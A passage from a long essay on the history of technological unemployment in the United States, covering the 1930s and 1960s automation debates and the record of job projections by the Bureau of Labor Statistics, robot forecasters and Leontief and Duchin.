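In 1940, the warnings would have seemed right. By 1937 national output was about 5% above its 1929 level, yet 7.7 million people were unemployed, more than the Technocrats had said and several times what Roosevelt's remark implied. According to Fortune's *How Can the U.S. Achieve Full Employment?* (1939), private employment outside farming rose from 27.7 million in 1932 to 34.6 million in 1937, then fell by more than two million in 1938. In October 1939 industrial production passed its 1937 peak with over a million fewer people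 at work, which Time attributed largely to better machinery. In 1940 the country produced about 20% more than in 1929 with almost the same number of workers, 47.5 million compared with 47.6 million.

The standard rates may overstate unemployment, because they count people employed by the WPA and similar programmes as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby counted them as employed and arrived at 9.2% for 1937 instead of 14.3%. By his count, about five million people were out of work that year, somewhat fewer than the Technocrats expected. But hours fell more than jobs and recovered less, as Neumann, Taylor and Fishback point out, so many people with jobs also had less work.

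In January 1940 Roosevelt told Congress that the country had not yet found a way to employ the surplus labour that industrial efficiency had created. Within three years there was a labour shortage. *Technology and Livelihood* (Fledderus and van Kleeck, 1944) described wartime workers who feared that unemployment would return when the war orders stopped. Some economists' projections in 1945 greatly overestimated postwar unemployment. Most of the 12.1 million people in the armed forces that year soon came home, but unemployment stayed below 4% through 1948. Factories employed about 10.7 million people in 1929, 11.0 million in 1940 and 15.6 million in 1948.

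Those who warned of technological unemployment in the 1930s were right about productivity, more so than they could have known. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) argues that 1929 to 1941 saw more technological progress than any comparable period in American history. He measures progress by multifactor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, which he calculates grew by 2.27% a year. At that rate, the same workers and equipment could produce about 31% more by 1941.

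Earlier figures had suggested the opposite. The economist John Kendrick found productivity growth of 2% a year in the 1920s and only 1.6% from 1929 to 1937. Field objects that Kendrick compared 1929, a year of full employment, with 1937, when 14.3% of workers were idle. Measured productivity usually rises and falls with the business cycle, so a fair comparison runs from one peak to the next. Field therefore ends the comparison in 1941, when unemployment had come down. The war could hardly have affected productivity by then, since only 2.5% of the military spending of 1941–45 had taken place by the end of that year.

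The choice of year matters, and 1941 was not quite a peak either, with unemployment still at 9.9%. But that should make Field's estimate too low, if anything. Alexopoulos and Cohen also found rapid progress between 1934 and 1941 using a different measure, the number of new books on technology.

### Were the machines to blame?

The facts so far fit two explanations. One is that machines made millions of workers redundant until a war created artificial demand for their labor. The other is that a collapse in spending put people out of work while productivity happened to be rising.

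The record from 1929 to 1933 strongly favours the second explanation. Output fell by about 26% and employment by about 19%, so the average worker was producing less in 1933 than in 1929. If machines had been replacing workers, output should have held up while jobs disappeared. The economist Meredith Givens estimated that mechanisation accounted for 10% to 15% of joblessness at most, and blamed the rest on "idle machines rather than the busy machines". Econlib quotes this from *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000), the historian Amy Sue Bix's book on the debate. Applied to 1933, when 12.8 million people were unemployed, his estimate would mean that up to 1.9 million had lost work to machines, which is a serious problem but a small part of the Depression.

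The recovery is harder to interpret. The labour force grew by about 13% between 1929 and 1940, and output per worker by about 20%. By Kaplan's condition, output had to grow by about 36% to bring unemployment back to its 1929 rate, but it grew by only 20%. If people would have produced and bought just as much without the new machines, these figures imply that everybody would have had a job, but the two sides disagreed about that assumption. Bix cites, for example, a union leader's figures for the car industry from 1923 to 1939. Productivity rose by 134%, but production rose by 212%, so employment grew by 30%. But in cigar making, machines, falling demand and the slump together eliminated at least 56,000 jobs between 1921 and 1935.

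Alexopoulos and Cohen tried to answer the question for the whole economy. They counted new technology titles in the Library of Congress catalogue for each year from 1909 to 1949, assuming that publishers bring out manuals when a technology reaches the market. They estimated that unemployment tended to fall in the years after an unexpected jump in titles. New car and electrical technologies raised employment, while new manufacturing machinery had little effect, perhaps because jobs building and repairing the machines offset those lost to them. They found no evidence that new technology significantly reduced employment, even in the short run.

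This is the best direct evidence on the period, but it rests on only about forty yearly observations. Publishers may also bring out more technical books when they expect a boom, which would make technology look better for jobs than it was. The results were almost the same when Alexopoulos and Cohen allowed for the unusual years from 1934 to 1939. They therefore suspect that New Deal policies slowed the recovery, a view that other economists dispute. Of 280 New Deal industry codes in force in 1934, 36 restricted new machinery or extra capacity.

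The years after 1945 are probably stronger evidence against the pessimists than the war itself, which shows only that a government can employ nearly everyone if it spends enough. If the machines of the 1930s had permanently reduced the need for labour, mass unemployment should have returned when the wartime spending stopped. It did not, even though the machines were still there and millions of soldiers needed jobs. This evidence is imperfect, because families had wartime savings to spend and the federal government had become more willing to support demand. We can reject the prediction of lasting mass unemployment, but we cannot tell how many people would have lost work to machines in an ordinary decade.

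The economist Hans Neisser made a similar point in 1942, in an article that EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) reproduces in part. Neisser thought the public vastly exaggerated technological unemployment. But he argued that citing the current unemployment rate against the theory was like rejecting the law of gravity because few people ever fall towards the centre of the earth.

Historians of the debate do not think that evidence ended it. Bix, who studied the public argument, writes that by 1940 the international crisis was leading Americans to see labour-saving machines as a virtue rather than the threat they had seemed in the Depression. Gregory Woirol, who studied the economists, concludes in a 1996 book that the pessimism disappeared with wartime full employment and the spread of Keynesian ideas about how to maintain it. Economic theory, however, had moved towards the pessimists.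 By the late 1940s the economists still working on the question agreed that the economy did not automatically guarantee new jobs for displaced workers. Even so, by the early 1950s most of the profession was as confident as it had been in the late 1920s.

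## The American automation debate of the 1960s and the record that followed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener did not share the confidence that most economists had regained by the early 1950s. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and he expected factories to run themselves on the same principles. In an unpublished 1949 article that BeyondTHC quotes, he warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factory owners adopted such machines while continuing to place so little value on people. He made a similar case in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. He thought the machines would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, barring another great war. He expected them to then cause worse unemployment than the Depression had, but unemployment in the 1960s stayed far below its Depression level.

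### From the 1955 hearings to the Triple Revolution

Congress first held hearings on automation in 1955. According to Time's *AUTOMATION*, Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, described an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He predicted that electronic controls would run entire plants and offices, and warned of mass unemployment if the government did not plan for the change.

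The subcommittee that heard him was calmer. Its report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), notes that none of the witnesses, including the union leaders, opposed automation. The subcommittee expected only a fairly small part of the labour force to be directly affected. It expected service work to replace more of the lost factory jobs than building the new machines would, since every worker in a television factory kept many local repairmen in business. But it warned against relying on new industries such as electronics, because they would be highly automated from the start, and added that a recession could make every adjustment harder.

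Recessions followed in 1957 and 1960, and the alarm grew. Akst recounts in *Automation Anxiety* that in 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. A union official at one plant expected 60% of his members to lose their jobs unless the working week became shorter. But only 180 of the machines were operating in the country. At 18 workers each, they could have replaced about 3,200 people in an economy with nearly 70 million jobs.

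The most famous warning came in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Johnson. Its 34 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin. More than 500 newspapers and magazines covered it within about a year, according to Modern Age. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee thought cybernation would provide almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

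The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than before, and that a durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Official statistics showed four million unemployed, but they left out many people who had given up looking, and the committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and did not have it. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and that the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

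Several of the committee's predictions were specific enough to check, and most of them failed quickly. The committee expected that private employers would not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years if computers spread to services, as many authorities anticipated. But private employers outside farming added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The committee also wrote that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially, but the rate for non-white workers fell from 9.8% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969. It was closer to the truth about people who had stopped looking for work. The share of men who were in the labour force kept falling, from 81% in 1964 to under 78% in 1976, although the overall share rose as more women took jobs.

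The economist Robert Heilbroner, who also signed the memorandum, argued more generally in 1965 that as machines took over more social tasks, they would gradually make human labour redundant, "at least, as we now think of 'labor'". He was especially worried about office work such as sorting, filing and checking, because it had absorbed many of the people whom farms and factories no longer needed. Akst counts him among the many clever people of the period who turned out to be wrong. That judgement is fair for the decades that followed, but Heilbroner gave no date, so nobody can show that his claim is false.

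### Too few skills or too little spending?

Both sides agreed that unemployment had been too high since the mid-1950s, but they disagreed about why. One side thought it was structural, meaning that the unemployed lacked the skills for the available jobs or lived in the wrong places. The economist Charles Killingsworth, the leading advocate of this view, argued that automation was shifting demand from less educated workers to more educated ones, so extra spending would produce shortages of skilled workers before it helped the people who most needed jobs. The president's Council of Economic Advisers and Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought instead that people and businesses were spending too little to employ everyone.

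In The New York Review of Books in August 1965, the sociologist Daniel Bell observed that the structural view had attracted an odd alliance. He wrote that some conservatives liked it because it implied that the government could retrain people instead of running deficits, while writers further to the left liked its implication that ordinary economic policy could not save the system.

The two views imply different patterns of unemployment. If technology had made certain workers unemployable, their unemployment should have risen relative to everyone else's. Bell reported that Solow, in lectures he gave in 1964, found no such change: the gaps in unemployment between regions had not widened between 1950 and 1960, and the shares of unemployment across occupations and industries had not changed. Bell also cited a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees in agencies that were rapidly installing computers.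 Over three years, computers displaced 1,628 of them, of whom 77% moved to another job at the same level and no more than 2% lost their jobs. But the government was hiring steadily, so the survey is weak evidence about industries that were not growing.

The economist Ben Seligman, another signer of the memorandum, pressed that point in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary. Output had been growing by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The industries that were shedding workers, such as cars, steel and clothing, were mature, and he doubted that their sales could ever grow enough to restore the lost jobs. He was probably right about many of those industries, but other employers still hired the workers.

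### The tax cut and the Vietnam War

A tax cut soon put the dispute to something close to a test. In October 1963, according to *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979), the Council's chairman told a Senate committee that a huge tax cut would by itself bring unemployment down to 4%. Congress passed a cut of about $14 billion in February 1964, when unemployment was 5.4%. The rate fell to about 4% by the end of 1965 and to 3.5% by 1969.

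During 1965 unemployment fell most among the least educated. It went from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress reported these figures in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) and explained them by comparing the labour market to a queue, in which employers start at the front and hire as many people as they need. When work is scarce, employers use education to choose among applicants, whether or not the job requires it. This puts the uneducated at the back of the queue, where they are unemployed until demand rises and employers reach them.

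The Vietnam War makes the fall in unemployment harder to interpret, because military spending rose and the army drafted young men who might otherwise have been looking for work. Unemployment had fallen to 4.4% by July 1965, when Johnson announced a large increase in troops, so about a percentage point of the fall came before the main build-up. The final drop to 4% came afterward. The draft probably doesn't explain all of the later improvement either. The armed forces grew by about 900,000 between 1965 and 1968. If all of them would otherwise have been unemployed, which is very unlikely, the 1968 rate would have been about 4.6% instead of 3.6%.

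The war therefore weakens the Council's claim that a tax cut alone was enough. *The Kennedy–Johnson Tax Cut* challenges the usual account of the cut as a triumph of policy, pointing to haphazard planning and numerical projections that could not be reconciled. But the war does much less to weaken the broader view that weak demand was the problem, since military spending is also demand. Bell had quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed that unemployment would last through another war like Korea. If workers had been unemployable, neither a war nor a tax cut should have put so many of them to work.

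Killingsworth also objected that government programmes lowered the reported unemployment rate, because people in publicly funded jobs and college work-study counted as employed. He calculated that the rate in June 1976 would have been 8.1% instead of 7.5% if these people had counted as unemployed, or if the programmes had not expanded so quickly. A similar correction for the 1960s would presumably be smaller, because many of the programmes were new, but they may have caused part of the fall in the rate in those years.

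### The 1966 Commission

Congress set up the Commission in August 1964 and asked it to look ten years ahead. Its 14 members included union leaders such as Reuther, company heads such as Thomas Watson of IBM, and both Bell and Solow, so it was not neutral in the dispute over demand.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress found that technological change had sped up but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred", and it did not expect one in the next decade. In its best-known phrase, technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission rejected two extreme views: that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete, and that technology caused no serious social problems.

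It relied mainly on output per hour, reasoning that any technological revolution large enough to transform the economy would show up there. In the private economy, output per hour had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Output per hour doubles in 36 years at the first rate and in about 22 at the second. Much of the increase in growth came from farming. Without agriculture, growth had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. Bell argued that even the farm gains owed more to surplus workers leaving for better-paid jobs than to automation.

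The Commission also looked at how long inventions took to reach the market. Frank Lynn had studied 20 major innovations for it, with these average times in years:

| Period | Discovery to recognition of commercial potential | Recognition to first commercial product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Almost all of the time saved was in the first stage, before a company decided to develop something. After that decision, development took nearly as long as before. Consumer products also took less time to arrive than industrial ones, an average of 20 years compared with 34.

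These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because 20 cases split among three periods leaves only a few in each. Lynn included only innovations whose commercial development had begun by 1950, so the last row probably includes only a handful. Bell pointed out that people who cite fast inventions such as the transistor tend to forget those that have not yet succeeded, like cheap atomic energy. A second study for the Commission, by the economist Edwin Mansfield, followed 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster than in the past. Once an innovation in his sample had been introduced, it took another one to 15 years for half of the industry's firms to adopt it.

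The Commission concluded that a major discovery might still take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. It therefore expected most of the technologies that would matter by 1976 to be on the market already or close to it. Ogburn's committee had reasoned the same way in 1937 but had assumed longer lags.

To explain unemployment, the Commission applied the condition Irving Kaplan had used in the 1930s, adding an allowance for shorter working hours. Output had grown by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960. The Commission calculated that growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have kept unemployment from rising, and blamed passive government policy for the shortfall.

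It rejected the Triple Revolution's diagnosis but recommended some similar remedies, including a minimum family income. It also wanted the government to act as employer of last resort. But by then attention had moved to Vietnam and inflation, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Jerry Prout's history of the debate.

Reuther and Joseph Beirne, another union leader who had testified in 1955, both signed the report. They complained in a separate comment that it lacked urgency, but they agreed that solving the problems of the next ten years was economically feasible and that the obstacles were mainly political. This was a much milder view than Reuther's earlier warning of mass unemployment.

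### The ten years after the report

The Commission was right that productivity growth would not rise sharply, but it did not foresee that growth would fall. It had expected output per hour in the whole economy to keep growing at close to its post-war rate of 2.8% a year, and perhaps somewhat faster in the longer run. In American business, where growth had been faster than in the economy as a whole, it averaged a little over 2% a year from 1966 to 1976, and only slightly more than 1% from 1973 to 1979. The debate had been about whether productivity was growing quickly or very quickly, and few people on any side had expected its growth to slow.

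The forecast about inventions also did well at first. Bell had previewed the evidence in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, writing that technologies not already introduced were unlikely to have a substantial effect on the economy before 1975, and that unknown technologies were unlikely to be important before 1985. The microprocessor, which nobody had built in 1965, went on sale in 1971. It had little effect on the economy by 1975, so the first half of the prediction holds. The second half is doubtful, because by 1985 microprocessors were running millions of personal computers and many factory controls.

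Unemployment rose from 3.8% in 1966 to 7.7% in 1976, but not for the reason the pessimists had given. They had argued that machines would save labour faster than the economy could create jobs. Output per worker grew by only about 1% a year, more slowly than before. The labour force grew by about 2.4% a year, faster than the 1.9% that the Commission had forecast for the first five years, as the baby boom generation and more women looked for work. Output therefore had to grow by about 3.4% a year to keep unemployment steady, and it grew by about 3%. A shortfall of 0.4 points a year for ten years accounts for nearly all of the rise.

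The Commission made its forecast almost impossible to refute by writing that any rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, not technology. It also assumed that a government could always raise demand if it chose to, and the jobs projections it published for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment. By 1974 consumer prices were rising by 11% a year, and more spending threatened to make inflation worse.

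A reviewer of the report anticipated this problem in December 1966, asking in The New York Review of Books how the government could stop higher wages and prices from using up the benefit of a deficit. The reviewer noted that economists had no answer and that the Commission had not even raised the question.

The same reviewer made a more basic objection by comparing workers to horses. About twenty million horses worked in the United States in 1910. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would have found steady growth in jobs and in oats per horse, and would have recommended keeping demand high enough to employ them all. After trucks and tractors arrived, farms kept fewer horses and output per horse soared, but no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The reviewer thought that people could in principle lose their jobs the same way, although voters would not allow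 it, and that the real question was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines.

The usual reply is comparative advantage, which Bell explained with an example from Herbert Simon. If a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer, an economy should employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. People keep the work at which machines have the smallest lead. This shows that people will have useful work to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but the value of their work no longer covered the cost of their feed. The record of 1966 to 1976 does not settle this argument, because machines of that period could do only a small part of what people did.

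### Simon and Heilbroner on income

Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. He made bold predictions about thinking machines, but in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) he expected the economy to absorb the machines and keep growing, with full employment. He forecast average family incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, in mid-1960s prices.

Heilbroner thought these numbers were implausible on their face. He extended the series to $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 after a century, as Akst recounts. He argued that long before then, families would run out of things they wanted to buy, and that this limit on demand would also limit jobs unless the economy became a "collective vomitorium".

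In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon replied that people could think of reasonable ways to spend $112,000 if they had a little warning. He pointed out that, after half a century of rapid technological progress, unemployment was below 4% and falling. He wrote that the problems of his own generation and the next would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

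Simon was right about scarcity but far too optimistic about income. In 1986 dollars, his forecast for that year comes to about $47,000, while the average family received about $35,000. In 2006 dollars, his forecast for that year comes to about $174,000, while the average was about $77,000. The gap is even wider for the median family, which had about $58,000. Heilbroner described the forecast as 3% growth a year, but incomes must grow 3.5% a year to double every twenty years. The productivity slowdown alone made that growth very unlikely.

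Heilbroner's ceiling was never tested in the way he had in mind, because the average family never became that rich. But many families did have $174,000 or more by 2006, and they showed little sign of having run out of uses for it. Simon's forecast of full employment has a mixed record. Unemployment was 4.6% in 2006 but had been more than twice as high in the deep recession of 1982.

### Who lost work

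The Commission pointed out that average unemployment greatly understated how many people experienced it. In 1964 about 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of these had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely.

Farming lost the most people. Output per hour on farms rose by 5.7% a year after the war while farm output grew by only 1.4% a year, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Those who left with a good education generally did well elsewhere, but many of the others, in the Commission's words, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

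Mechanical cotton pickers and other machines pushed Black workers in the rural South off the land. When they reached the cities, employers discriminated against them and there were fewer factory jobs they could qualify for. In early 1966, factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. The Commission warned that if non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times the national rate. The actual ratio was about 1.7, but 1975 was a recession year, and nearly 15% of Black workers were unemployed.

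Coal mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, partly because machines replaced miners and partly because customers were switching to oil and gas. Rising national demand helped laid-off miners in Appalachia much less than it helped laid-off car workers in Detroit, because mining towns had few other employers and miners' skills were of little use elsewhere.

Killingsworth's worry about less educated workers also looks better founded over a longer period. Akst cites estimates by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that, after inflation, the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for men who had not finished high school. These figures reflect men who stopped working as well as lower pay. Imports, more competition for jobs and the severe recession at the end of the period all contributed, and it is unclear how much of the decline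 machines caused.

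## Numerical projections of jobs from the 1960s to the 2010s

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first projections for individual occupations in an appendix to the 1966 Commission's report. It has issued new ones about every two years since, largely to help young people choose careers. Unlike most warnings about automation, the projections give numbers for a stated year, so readers can check them.

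### How a job projection is built

The Bureau starts with the size of the future labour force and subtracts an assumed number of unemployed people, as Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, explains. It then forecasts what households, businesses and governments will buy, and traces those purchases back through their suppliers. More cars require more steel, which requires more iron ore. Dividing each industry's output by its expected output per worker gives the industry's employment. Finally, analysts split those jobs among occupations, using surveys of who works in the industry and their own judgement about new technology. For one occupation in one industry:

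$$\text{jobs} = \frac{\text{industry output}}{\text{output per worker}} \times \text{occupation's share of the industry's jobs}$$

Suppose banks employ 1,000 people, of whom 300 are tellers. A forecaster expects that over ten years output will grow by 20%, output per worker will grow by 10%, and cash machines will reduce tellers from 30% to 25% of the staff. Banks will then employ 1,000 × 1.2 / 1.1, or about 1,091 people, including 273 tellers, a fall of 9%. Now suppose the forecaster is exactly right about the machines, but output grows by 35%. Banks will employ about 1,227 people, including 307 tellers. The number of tellers rises slightly because demand grew about one percentage point a year faster than expected.

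Something similar happened to clerical workers in American finance between 1972 and 1982. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, calculate that finance companies would have lost 138,000 clerical jobs if nothing but the clerical share of their staff had changed. But growth in the economy and in the industry added about 881,000.

### The Bureau's record

Rosenthal compares five sets of projections with what happened to total employment:

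| Period | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 20% | 20% |
| 1960–1975 | 33% | 31% |
| 1968–1980 | 25% | 31% |
| 1980–1990 | 19% | 20% |
| 1984–1995 | 15% | 22% |

The largest misses were both underestimates. In 1995 the country had 7.3 million more jobs than the Bureau had projected eleven years before.

The accuracy of these totals doesn't show that the Bureau could predict what machines would do. The Bureau began by assuming a rate of unemployment, which ruled out mass technological unemployment from the start. Its projections succeeded mostly because employment stayed roughly proportional to the number of people who wanted work, which the Bureau forecast well.

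The projections for individual occupations are a harder test, and the Bureau did much worse on them. Its average error was between 21% and 24% in each of the four sets that Rosenthal examines, and did not improve over time despite better data and models. Carey and Kasunic's *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* (1982) reports that the Bureau's projections for 1980 were too low by 444,000 for cashiers and too high by 181,000 for telephone operators. The Bureau also underestimated the number of bank tellers by more than 30%, mainly because banking grew faster than expected. The error for telephone operators came mainly from its assumptions about staffing, as phone companies needed fewer operators than it had assumed.

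The projections for 1984 to 1995 included these hits and misses:

| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | +5% | +10% |
| Cashiers | +30% | +53% |
| File clerks | +3% | +31% |
| Computer systems analysts, engineers and scientists | +64% | +181% |
| Computer programmers | +78% | +27% |
| Switchboard operators | +29% | −7% |
| Typists and word processors | +3% | −28% |
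| Stenographers | −41% | −39% |

The projections for typists show that forecasters can correctly predict a machine's effect on jobs and still underestimate its size. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) reports that it seemed clear in 1984 that word processors would reduce the need for typists. The analysts lowered their estimates of how many typists each industry would use, but not by nearly enough.

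The Bureau often failed to foresee that an occupation would shrink. Of the 348 occupations it could check for 1984 to 1995, 117 shrank, and it had projected a decline in only 37 of those. Rosenthal acknowledges an apparent reluctance to project declines, and for 1996 to 2006 the Bureau projected them in many more occupations. Although the Bureau underestimated how many jobs the economy would create, its record offers little reassurance to workers in threatened occupations.

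To find the source of the errors, Bureau staff recalculated the 1995 projections twice, once with the actual size of each industry and once with the actual mix of occupations within it. The Bureau had overestimated the number of oil-field labourers by 190%, and the larger error there was in the size of the industry. Across all occupations, however, errors in the occupational mix mattered more. A forecast can be right about automation and still be wrong about jobs because it misjudges demand, as happened with the tellers, but forecasters often get the automation wrong too.

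### A simpler method that did better

Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, criticised the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1981 projections. The Bureau had expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to account for 28% of employment growth from 1978 to 1990, but by 1989 they had accounted for 52%. It had expected factory operatives, labourers, farm workers and service workers to account for 34%, but they had accounted for only 9%. The number of machine operators fell by 10%, whereas the Bureau had projected growth of 14%.

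Bishop and Carter then tried a simple alternative. They took twelve broad groups of occupations, calculated how quickly each group's share of employment had changed from 1972 to 1980, and assumed the share would keep changing at the same rate until 1989. The average error was 6.5 percentage points, about half the Bureau's 13.3. They think the Bureau did badly because it had recently switched to a new survey. Without reliable trends for each industry, the Bureau had mostly assumed the mix of occupations would stay the same.

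The advantage of the simple method may be partly luck. When Bishop and Carter allowed for the business cycle, which they considered better in principle, the error rose to 8.4 points. For the 1970s, Carey and Kasunic found that straight trend lines were more accurate than the Bureau's projections for 46 of 64 occupations, but some were so far off that the trend lines' average error, weighted by employment, was slightly larger. Trend lines also missed the slowdown in clerical hiring during the 1980s. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so past employment figures showed little of their effect. Extrapolation is therefore least reliable just before a machine comes into wide use.

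### Robots

*Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) collected several extreme forecasts about robots from the early 1980s. Pat Choate expected robots and foreign competition to displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers, many of them by the late 1980s. Two other writers expected robots to create work for as many as 1.5 million technicians by 1990. But even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by then, which would have meant ten technicians for every robot.

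Hunt and Hunt instead started from the number of robots, estimating that American factories had about 7,000 at the end of 1982 and would have 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. They projected that these robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000. They expected robots to take over 27% to 37% of car painters' jobs, but thought normal staff turnover would make significant layoffs unnecessary.

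American factories had only about 40,000 robots in 1990, so even this sceptical forecast was too high. If each robot replaced two workers, as Hunt and Hunt's figures imply, robots had eliminated about 80,000 jobs in an economy with well over 100 million. *Will They Do Windows?* (*Reason*, 1989) observed that robots had mostly been used for the least desirable work, and that fears that workers would become obsolete had so far been excessive.

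Longer-range forecasts did no better. According to *Industrial Robots*, an article from the period, researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University estimated that only a few million of the country's 24 million industrial jobs would remain by 2010. Mining, construction and manufacturing together employed about 24 million people in 1980 and still employed about 18 million in 2010, even after a deep recession and a decade of rising imports from China.

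### Leontief and Duchin's model

After his 1982 warning about the future of human labour, Wassily Leontief tried to measure the effect of automation with Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University. They used input-output analysis, the method for which he had won a Nobel Prize. In its simplest form, a table *A* records how much each industry must buy from every other industry to produce one unit of output. If final buyers want the goods *d*, total output *x* must cover both their purchases and those of the industries themselves:

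$$x = Ax + d \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = (I - A)^{-1}d$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by the labour it needs per unit and adding the results gives total employment. The method can capture effects on other industries that a study of one factory would miss. A welding robot reduces the labour needed to make a car, but making the robot and the steel in it also takes labour.

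Leontief and Duchin compared several scenarios for the period up to 2000. One assumed no further automation after 1980, and two assumed that computers, robots and electronic office equipment would spread at a moderate or a fast pace. With fast automation, the economy could produce the same goods with about 11 million fewer workers in 1990 and 20 million fewer in 2000 than with no further automation. Clerical workers would fall from 17.8% of employment in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000.

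The 20 million figure was not a forecast of unemployment. The model assumed that productivity would grow only through computer-based automation. Hunt and Hunt point out that all three scenarios therefore required more workers than the country was likely to have. A fourth scenario addressed this by keeping the fast automation but reducing demand until there were enough workers to meet it. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the transition well. This conclusion was far milder than Leontief's earlier warning, and it was right. Employment rose from 99 million in 1980 to 119 million in 1990 and 137 million in 2000, when unemployment was 4%.

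Their projections for particular occupations were much less accurate. The table compares the fourth scenario with the Bureau's projections and the actual changes. The definitions of the occupations differ somewhat, and the Bureau had the advantage of starting two years later.

| Group | Fourth scenario, 1982–95 | Bureau, 1984–95 | Actual, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +34% | +15% | +22% |
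| Clerical workers, without cashiers | −5% | +10% | +21% |
| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | −7% | +7% | +1% |
| Bank tellers | −18% | +5% | +10% |
| Managers | +11% | +20% | +33% |
| Professional and technical workers | +59% | +22% | +34% |
| Farm workers | +46% | −4% | −1% |

The Bureau's projections were closer in every row of the table. In the model, people would need more food and computers would not help farmers much, so many more farmers would be needed. Hunt and Hunt note that nobody really expected such an increase.

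Leontief and Duchin expected automation to hit clerical workers hardest. They assumed that a typist with a word processor could do the work of five typists, and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Hunt and Hunt traced the first assumption to a short, unsigned trade magazine article, whose estimate was five times more optimistic than those in the other articles cited. They also objected that the model held demand fixed. If computers made office work cheaper, banks and insurers could lower their prices and sell more. Offices would also produce more paperwork, because a word processor makes it easy to ask for another draft.

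Hunt and Hunt expected clerical employment to grow at an average or slightly below-average rate. They were almost exactly right: it grew by 21% from 1984 to 1995, while all employment grew by 22%. But they may have been too dismissive of the longer-term threat. The combined employment of secretaries, typists and stenographers had already stopped growing by 1995. Office and administrative employment as a whole fell from about 19.5 million in 2003 to about 18 million in 2019, while total employment rose. Leontief and Duchin were right that computers would eventually shrink office work, but they predicted it at least a decade too early.

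### European warnings and the National Academy report

In 1978 the French officials Simon Nora and Alain Minc reported to President Giscard d'Estaing on the computerisation of society. They thought computers would let banks and insurance companies cut their staff by as much as 30% over ten years. French banks made no such cuts in the 1980s. The consultancy Prognos made a more modest forecast for European car factories, where it expected robots to eliminate 63,400 jobs by 1990. A General Motors study forecast that half of all assembly-line jobs would disappear by 1986, but American carmakers employed more people that year than in 1982, partly because of the recovery from the recession.

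Europe's general pessimism about jobs is easier to defend than these projections. Unemployment in France roughly doubled between 1978 and 1987 and stayed high. But machines were not the main cause by the 1966 Commission's test, which was whether output per worker was growing faster. It was growing more slowly than in the 1960s, when France had close to full employment.

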